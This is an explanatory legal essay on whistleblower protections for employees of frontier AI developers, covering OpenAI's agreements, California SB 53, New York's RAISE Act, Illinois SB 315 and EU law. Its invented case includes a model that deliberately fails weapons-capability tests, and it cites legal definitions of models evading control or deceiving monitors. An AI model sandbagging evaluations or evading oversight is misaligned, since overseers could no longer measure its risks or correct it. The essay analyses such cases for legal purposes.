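On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

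1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
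4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

William Saunders, who signed the letter, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the first principle concerns opinions and facts that are already public. He says a company or legislature would still have to turn all four principles into precise rules.

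Most of the criticism was about the fourth demand. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, objected that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that information from a frontier developer can be dangerous in itself. He also feared it would damage trust inside the companies, where leaders had tolerated public talk of catastrophe on the understanding that nobody leaked. Zvi quotes him at length in *OpenAI #8*. He is far more sympathetic to the signatories than Achiam is, but agrees that the demand is "asking a lot".

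Achiam's description omits the signatories' agreement that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous internal and regulatory process, once an adequate one exists. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Achiam is largely right if the employee decides, but the principle protects almost nobody if that decision belongs to the company.

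Other critics wanted more disclosure. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a centre at Northwestern University, complained that the signatories had written about their contracts instead of the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also found little substance in the specific charges. Kokotajlo had made only one in The New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft disputed at the time. Platformer gave the signatories' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employee who gives no details has nothing alarming to report or is not allowed to report it.

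### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower award. If they were right, the terms resembled those for which the SEC had already penalised KBR and Monolith under Rule 21F-17.

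Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether the SEC was investigating and how many employees had asked permission to speak to federal authorities. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint. The agency does not normally announce when it closes an inquiry, so it may have found no violation, accepted OpenAI's changes as sufficient, or never looked closely.

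### When courts refuse to enforce a promise of silence

American courts start from freedom of contract, which LawAI explains generally lets competent adults sign away any right unless the agreement would violate an important public policy. Under the usual test, from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court refuses to enforce a term if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The case for refusing is strongest when an employee reports a suspected crime to the authorities. It is weaker when the employee reports a danger that breaks no law to an agency, as in version A of the invented case, and weakest when the employee goes to the press.

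OpenAI's exit agreements may also have lacked consideration. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange for the other's promise. Vox found that OpenAI offered employees only equity they had already earned in exchange for lifelong silence, and a company generally cannot buy a new promise with something it already owes. OpenAI could have answered that the equity had always depended on signing a release, and employees could have replied that a release of legal claims is not a promise never to criticise. Aschenbrenner's position was different. According to Zvi, OpenAI fired him just before his first equity vested and offered him nearly $1 million of it if he signed. He refused the offer, which would have been a genuine exchange because OpenAI did not yet owe him the equity.

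Courts are less forgiving when employees take documents. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso learned that the military contractor she worked for was eliminating her job. She copied about 11 gigabytes of files, including privileged legal communications and other companies' trade secrets, and said she needed them for a fraud case on the government's behalf. The company sued her for breaching her confidentiality agreement and won. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one, because no reasonable exception would cover copying on that scale. The court wrote that an employee seeking such an exception would have to justify why taking the documents was reasonably necessary to the claim.

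The Ninth Circuit covers California, so the decision matters to employees of most frontier developers. A tester who kept the two contradictory results and the prompts behind them could try to explain why each was necessary. Someone who downloaded the whole archive of safety tests, in case it proved useful, would be in Cafasso's position. But it is hard to know in advance which files an investigator will need, and an employee who expects to lose access tomorrow is strongly tempted to take everything.

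### What labour law and California law add

Federal labour law limits some gag clauses even when no one is reporting a crime. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology workers, describes the main ruling, *McLaren Macomb* (2023). The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise and discuss working conditions, held that a Michigan hospital broke the law just by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

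It is uncertain how much the ruling helps AI employees. The right covers workers acting together over their conditions of employment, and a model's danger to people outside the company may not count as such a condition. The statute also excludes supervisors, who may include the heads of safety teams. A federal appeals court enforced the Board's order in September 2024 but did not endorse the Board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that promoted a broad reading of the ruling. Encode warns that the ruling does not give employees blanket permission to ignore an NDA.

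California restricts gag clauses more directly. An employer may not adopt a rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government, or forbid them to discuss their working conditions. Since 2022, the Silenced No More Act has also required any non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement to state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must tell the departing employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so, a minimum that OpenAI's seven-day deadline would barely have met.

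None of these provisions clearly covers the tester in version A, who has no unlawful act to report.

### Why a doubtful clause still deters

An employee who thinks an NDA is void can find out for certain only by breaking it. In an American lawsuit, even the winner usually pays their own lawyers. The employee also can't predict the outcome, because courts applying the public policy test weigh interests case by case. The possible loss under OpenAI's agreement had no upper limit.

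Arbitration prolongs the uncertainty about whether a clause is enforceable. When an employment contract requires disputes to go to a private arbitrator, a ruling that a clause is void binds only the two parties and usually stays confidential. The company can keep using the clause, and the next employee who reads it is unlikely to know about the ruling.

An employer can use equity as leverage over employees without suing them. Dismissed employees lose any equity that has not yet vested. At OpenAI even vested equity was at risk, because the incorporation papers let the company reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and choose who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This assurance covered people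 who joined competitors, but OpenAI did not mention people who criticised the company.

Money may not have been the main deterrent for everyone. A former OpenAI employee who went on to work with METR, and who had signed the agreement, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that the financial penalties had never affected any decision. This person had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, and cared more about a reputation for keeping promises, because developers would otherwise not share confidential information. The comment names three stronger pressures on researchers:

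- ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything learned on the inside
- the informal power of developers to withhold cooperation or make life harder for one's colleagues
- a wish to be seen as a neutral expert

This is one person's view, but it is consistent with the law. A capability finding is almost always confidential, so removing a non-disparagement clause would help the tester in the hypothetical case very little. Hilton made a similar point after OpenAI's reversal, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. He credited the company for the change but said employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages if they disclosed anything.

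### What the companies changed

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, after public discussion of those agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. McCandlish added that Anthropic would not enforce those already signed, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. This permission mattered because secrecy had made OpenAI's terms hard to challenge. But both companies acted voluntarily, and LawAI points out that the law that allowed OpenAI's original terms did not change.

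OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. The company has also run an anonymous hotline since spring 2024. According to AIWI, no other major AI company had published its full whistleblowing policy at the time of the January update. Anthropic had described parts of its own and promised to publish the rest.

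The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether their agreements allow safety disclosures. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each received 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores measure only what companies have made public, so a developer whose unpublished contracts allow safety disclosures could still get a 0.

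AIWI sees several weaknesses in OpenAI's policy. The policy does not clearly separate the people who investigate a complaint from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. OpenAI also gives no assurance that it won't use attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of a later lawsuit. And the company's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, in which case a dismissed employee would have to persuade a judge or arbitrator that a policy OpenAI can rewrite at any time is a binding contract.

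## California, New York and Illinois write rules for AI developers, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each completed a law aimed at frontier developers. Developers cannot change these laws at will, as they can their own whistleblowing policies. Only California's law is in force so far; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states also have general whistleblower statutes that cover employees of AI companies, and in some situations these protect more people than the new laws do.

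### The general whistleblower laws

California's main whistleblower statute is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) shows that it protects employees who report information to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a California developer can't defeat a tester's claim by arguing that the tester was hired to find dangers. An employer that retaliates may owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, in addition to other remedies.

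Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 exempts employer policies that protect trade secret information, and actions against employees who breach that confidentiality. A developer that fired a tester for giving test prompts to the state could argue that the prompts were trade secrets and that the section therefore did not apply. The federal immunity of 2016 would not clearly help the tester, because it blocks trade secret liability but does not forbid dismissal.

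Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law covers former employees and individual contractors and has no exception for trade secrets, according to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. Threatening to report a worker's immigration status counts as retaliation, which matters in an industry with many foreign researchers.

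New York employees must make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before they tell a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the company would destroy or conceal evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception would cover a tester whose managers have seen the results and are going ahead with the release. An employee has two years to sue and can ask a jury for lost pay, reinstatement and, if the retaliation was wilful, punitive damages. An employee whose claim had no basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

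The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects reports of the same kind of danger, but employees need only a good-faith belief and do not have to notify the employer before going to the government. It also covers disclosures to a board member, or to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure. Read literally, this could include disclosures to a manager at an outside evaluator, which most whistleblower statutes do not cover.

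Employees usually depend on the law of the state where they work, and most staff of frontier developers work in California. California's general whistleblower statute is the least useful of the three states' to an employee who finds a danger that breaks no law.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the whistleblower rules apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some other duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Commentary written before the final amendments may give this revenue threshold as $100 million.

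The Act protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests for biological weapons risk fits this definition well, but an engineer who discovers the same risk while repairing a server probably does not and would have to rely on section 1102.5. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

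A covered employee may report a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. Reports of danger are the real change in California law, because the employee doesn't have to identify a violation. However, the Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

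- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model does not count, and neither does a fall in share value.

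A developer's lawyer could contest several of these conditions. In the invented case, the tester found that the model gave a novice serious help when its safeguards were removed. The lawyer could argue that the help fell short of expert level, or that the risk is not material because the public will only get the version with safeguards. The tester needs only reasonable cause for the belief, not proof, but would still have to explain how a test score implies a risk of more than 50 casualties. The whistleblower chapter helps employees by referring to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so a danger from a frontier developer's smaller models can count too.

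The employee may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, outside evaluators and California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 assigns that office to receive incident reports. An employee who reports a violation to the office can use section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but someone who reports only a danger should go to the Attorney General.

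### Trade secrets, contracts and remedies

Unlike section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no exception for trade secrets. A covered employee who gives the Attorney General the prompts behind a dangerous result therefore has a stronger claim if fired than a colleague who relies on section 1102.5. But SB 53 does not expressly grant immunity from a trade secret lawsuit. If the employee suspects no violation, the federal immunity does not apply either, and the developer could try to sue. The employee would argue that a lawsuit over a protected report is retaliation. That reading seems reasonable, but SB 53 does not define "retaliation".

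The Act also bars a frontier developer from making, adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The ban resembles the SEC's Rule 21F-17, and under it an ordinary NDA cannot lawfully stop a tester from going to the Attorney General. A developer may still restrict what employees tell the press. SB 53's fines do not apply to its whistleblower chapter, so the Act does not give any agency a power like the SEC's to penalise a company for its contract wording alone.

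Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update the person who reports monthly on the investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the employee accuses. This should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a finding. But the Act requires only a "reasonable" process, not an independent investigator, so it does not fix the weakness that AIWI identified in OpenAI's policy.

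An employee who sues has the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley, and one who wins can recover attorney's fees. The court can also temporarily order the employer to stop the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. For someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on the job, a quick order may help more than damages years later. The chapter does not list damages or reinstatement, although it preserves remedies under other laws. It also doesn't stop employers from requiring arbitration.

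### What the legislature cut

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly debate, lists the late amendments to the bill. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. They also exempted developers' risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Companies instead send the state confidential summaries.

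Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The removal of contractors from eligibility supports this criticism, because developers hire outside specialists for the kind of red teaming that finds dangerous capabilities. But "illusion" overstates the problem, because testers on a developer's own safety staff gained protection for reporting dangers that break no law, which California's general whistleblower statute had never offered.

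Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a broader bill would have failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047 in 2024, after critics objected to what Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls its heavy-handed mandates. The state Senate passed SB 53 a year later by 29 votes to 8. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

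This history explains the bill's modest scale better than it explains why the bill dropped contractors. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill after that change. According to the Assembly analysis, they objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry and called the danger standard "inherently subjective". They preferred existing laws, which mostly depend on illegal acts and so draw clearer lines. They have a point about clarity, but they were wrong to write that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health. That Act covers reports of fraud and violations of SEC rules.

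### How a duty to publish widens protection

SB 53 may help employees most through the duties it places on companies. The main ones are:

- A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it.
- When it releases a new model, or earlier, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.
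- It must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours when the incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable.

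Only the Attorney General can seek the fines, which apply only to large frontier developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. But an employee's protection does not depend on the size of the fine. Breaking one of these duties is illegal, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe a company has done so can report it under section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered". A suspected violation also satisfies the purpose requirement of the federal trade secret immunity, so the employee can give the technical evidence to an official or an attorney in confidence.

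Version B of the invented case becomes fairly straightforward, because a developer that knew its own tester's results would struggle to show that its claim of low risk was reasonable.

SB 53 changes more in version A, where the developer says nothing about biological risk. A large frontier developer that releases a model now has to summarise its risk assessments and their results, so leaving out both findings would probably be a violation. The developer could respond that the duty covers only assessments carried out under its framework, that the tester was improvising, or that a summary need not mention every test. The developer can also wait until the day of release to publish. A tester who speaks up the week before is therefore warning of a violation that has not happened yet, and would do better to report the danger than the expected omission. A frontier developer with revenues below $500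 million does not have to publish results, so its silence can still be lawful.

The deception result could create a duty to report even before release. A critical safety incident includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. In the invented case, the model deliberately failed tests of its weapons ability, which were not designed to provoke deception. The tester can therefore argue that an incident has occurred and that the developer has 15 days to report it. The developer could answer that a capability test is neither a control nor monitoring. The weapons result alone is not an incident because nobody has been hurt.

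Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The trade groups wanted companies to be allowed to withhold such material without giving a reason. Requiring a reason helps employees, because those who have read the original can tell whether the developer is being honest. An employee could report a redaction as a violation if the developer deleted a bare warning and called it a trade secret, a claim the reasoning in *Monsanto* would not support.

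The public may still not learn of a finding. Employee reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to legislators, the governor or federal agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions as California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory template, but the laws differ considerably on whistleblowing.

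| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Own whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |
| State's general law protects reports of lawful dangers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
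| Independent audit | No | No | Annual |

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower clause. A National Law Review article describes one that would have protected disclosures to the developer or the Attorney General, so employees should check the statute before relying on summaries of it. The Act requires companies to publish risk assessments and forbids misleading statements, and section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a breach of either duty. Employees and contractors in New York therefore have good protection against dismissal, but they lack California's ban on contracts that prevent disclosure and its anonymous internal channel.

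New York's RAISE Act makes a new office in the Department of Financial Services partly responsible for enforcement. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could add disclosure duties without a new statute. Employees could then report violations of those duties.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) copies most of California's whistleblower clause, including the limit to covered employees. It also adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of disclosures, which closes the gap in California's law. The internal reporting provisions follow California's almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts enhanced internal reporting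 among the Illinois law's distinctive features.

Illinois did not copy California's provisions on the burden of proof, attorney's fees and temporary court orders, and its AI law creates no private right to sue. An employee who loses a job would have to rely on the general Whistleblower Act. SB 315 amends that Act to forbid retaliation against any employee, covered or not, who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The main Illinois protections specify who may receive a report, but the new sentence does not. An employee could argue that it therefore protects disclosures to journalists, which would be very unusual in American whistleblower law. An employer would reply that legislators cannot have meant to make such a large change by omitting a few words. No court has ruled on this because the amendment is not yet in force, and an employee who relied on it to go to the press would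 be taking a serious risk.

Illinois's largest addition is an annual audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it complies with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. An auditor who compares the tester's results with the published summary could discover the omission without any employee taking a risk, though the audit might come months after the release.

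### The first year of SB 53

California has not yet published figures on employee reports. The Attorney General's first anonymised annual summary is due from January 2027. The number may be hard to interpret, since a low count could mean that developers are behaving well, that internal channels work, or that employees are still afraid to report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports the approach of California's SB 53 but treats much of its implementation as unfinished. California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be, how to sort information about incidents, and which companies the rules should cover. The report recommends stronger outside evaluation and better ways to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents. It notes that risks that seemed hypothetical before SB 53 have since materialised, including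 models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its call for more verification does not obviously favour either company.

Its description of SB 53 as a way of generating evidence also shows why employees matter to the law. The state relies on developers to test their own models and describe the results. Until California is better able to check those descriptions, the people who ran the tests are among the few who can say that a published summary is wrong.

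### xAI's challenge to compelled disclosure

A court could strike down some of these duties, which would leave employees with fewer violations to report. The closest test so far is a lawsuit over a different California law, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the summary must address twelve listed topics. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over the law on 29 December 2025.

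xAI argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish information about them takes its property without compensation. It also claimed that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its complaint that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models. Other companies have found the law easier to live with. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

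On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found this claim too abstract. In 2020, the European Union's top court similarly expected drug companies to identify the passages they wanted to withhold and explain how disclosure would cause harm.

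The court held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and a more specific complaint might do better. It did not declare the law constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* less accurately calls the decision the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

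The property argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. The free speech argument could be a greater threat to the law, because developers who can redact trade secrets are still forced to speak. California defends AB 2013 as a requirement to give consumers factual information about a product, which the state considers ordinary commercial speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Courts generally give governments more room to require such disclosures.

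The same appeals court has let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but has temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The parties had argued over whether the laws compelled speech and whether the disclosures were purely factual (King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026)). A test score looks more like a measured emission, while a developer's overall judgement of catastrophic risk looks more like a forecast of financial risk. SB 53 requires companies to publish both kinds of information, so a court might uphold one part of the duty and strike down the other.

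If a court struck down the duty to publish results, or Congress overrode it, the developer in version A could again lawfully withhold them. The ban on misleading statements would be easier to defend, because a company can comply by saying nothing. SB 53's protection for a tester who reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General doesn't depend on the publication duty, since it applies even when the company has broken no law.

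## Whistleblower law in the European Union and the United Kingdom, 1998 to 2026

Frontier developers also employ people in London, Dublin and Paris, where employment law protects workers more than it does in most of the United States. Since the late 1990s, British law has protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. In 2019 the European Union (EU) adopted a law protecting people who report breaches of certain EU rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

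### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former workers. It also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so a tester at an outside evaluator could qualify. Colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report are protected too.

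A person who reports needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, public health or consumer protection. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it complies with the rule's wording. A breach that has not yet happened also counts if it is "very likely to occur", which helps a tester who reports before release.

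Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees can skip this channel and go straight to a national authority, which has the same deadlines but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press and the public, which Ganz and Koch advise American legislators not to attempt. Under Article 15, one of these conditions must apply:

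- The person has reported to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

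In their guide to the Directive, written for AI workers, Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report satisfies the first condition. But under the text of Article 15, a tester whose manager has ignored a warning for three months must still go to an authority before going to a newspaper, unless one of the other conditions applies.

If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. Employees can't sign these rights away, even in an agreement to take future disputes to arbitration.

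National laws do not always meet these standards. According to Koivula and Koch, every member state had adopted a law by July 2025, but a 2024 European Commission report found weaknesses in several of them, including in their protection against retaliation.

### Reports that contain trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as American law does. Article 5 requires courts to reject a company's claim against someone who disclosed a secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided the person acted to protect the general public interest. It also protects freedom of expression, including that of the media.

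Under Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, a report that contains trade secrets is lawful if it meets the Directive's conditions and the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Because EU law permits such a report, the person does not also have to prove the public-interest motive that Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires.

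Article 5 may be more useful to the tester in version A of the invented case, where the developer says nothing false. "Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" are broader than "illegal activity", and a court might apply them to a reckless but lawful release. However, Article 5 is only a defence against a trade secret claim and does not prevent dismissal.

Article 21 goes well beyond the American trade secret immunity, which covers only disclosures to officials and attorneys. Article 21 also blocks claims for breach of contract, copyright and data protection rules. Nor is a person liable for obtaining the documents, unless obtaining them was itself a crime. Timothy Loftus, whom an American court ordered to return Unum's papers despite the immunity, might have kept them under this rule. But the necessity requirement would still be hard to meet for someone who copied a company's whole archive.

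### The AI Act and the AI Office's channel

Article 87 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 87*, has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the whistleblower provision or its starting date.

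On the same day, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models and assess and mitigate their risks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

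According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these providers must also keep technical documentation that describes their evaluation strategies and results. In version A, a developer that left both findings out of this documentation would probably infringe the Act, even if it had told the public nothing. If the developer recorded them accurately and released the model anyway, it would be harder to determine whether it had done enough to reduce the risk. The public might not learn of the findings in either case, because the documentation goes to regulators on request.

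Employees can report suspected infringements directly to the AI Office, which opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox through which staff can ask follow-up questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's permitted users. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and normally to report back within three months. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, considers the safeguards promising but says it cannot verify them in practice.

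Koivula and Koch expect employees to have the strongest protection if they report to a national authority. The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection against retaliation, so the difference may be small at first. The difference could matter more if the AI Office does nothing, because the deadlines that allow a whistleblower to go public are written for national authorities. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called whistleblower protection a legal gap and asked for a channel with equal rights, including clear rules on public disclosure and trade secrets.

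The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, signatories are expected to promote a healthy risk culture. One of the measure's examples is a commitment not to retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risks to oversight authorities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Another is to tell workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, for instance by publishing it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The non-retaliation example covers concerns about risks, not only breaches of law, so it is broader than the Directive. But because it is only an example in a voluntary code, a dismissed employee could not easily sue over it.

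### Dangers that break no EU rule

The Directive protects a report only if the employee reasonably believes that someone has breached a listed EU rule or probably will, however serious the danger. A developer that releases a dangerous model only outside the EU may not breach any of these rules. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

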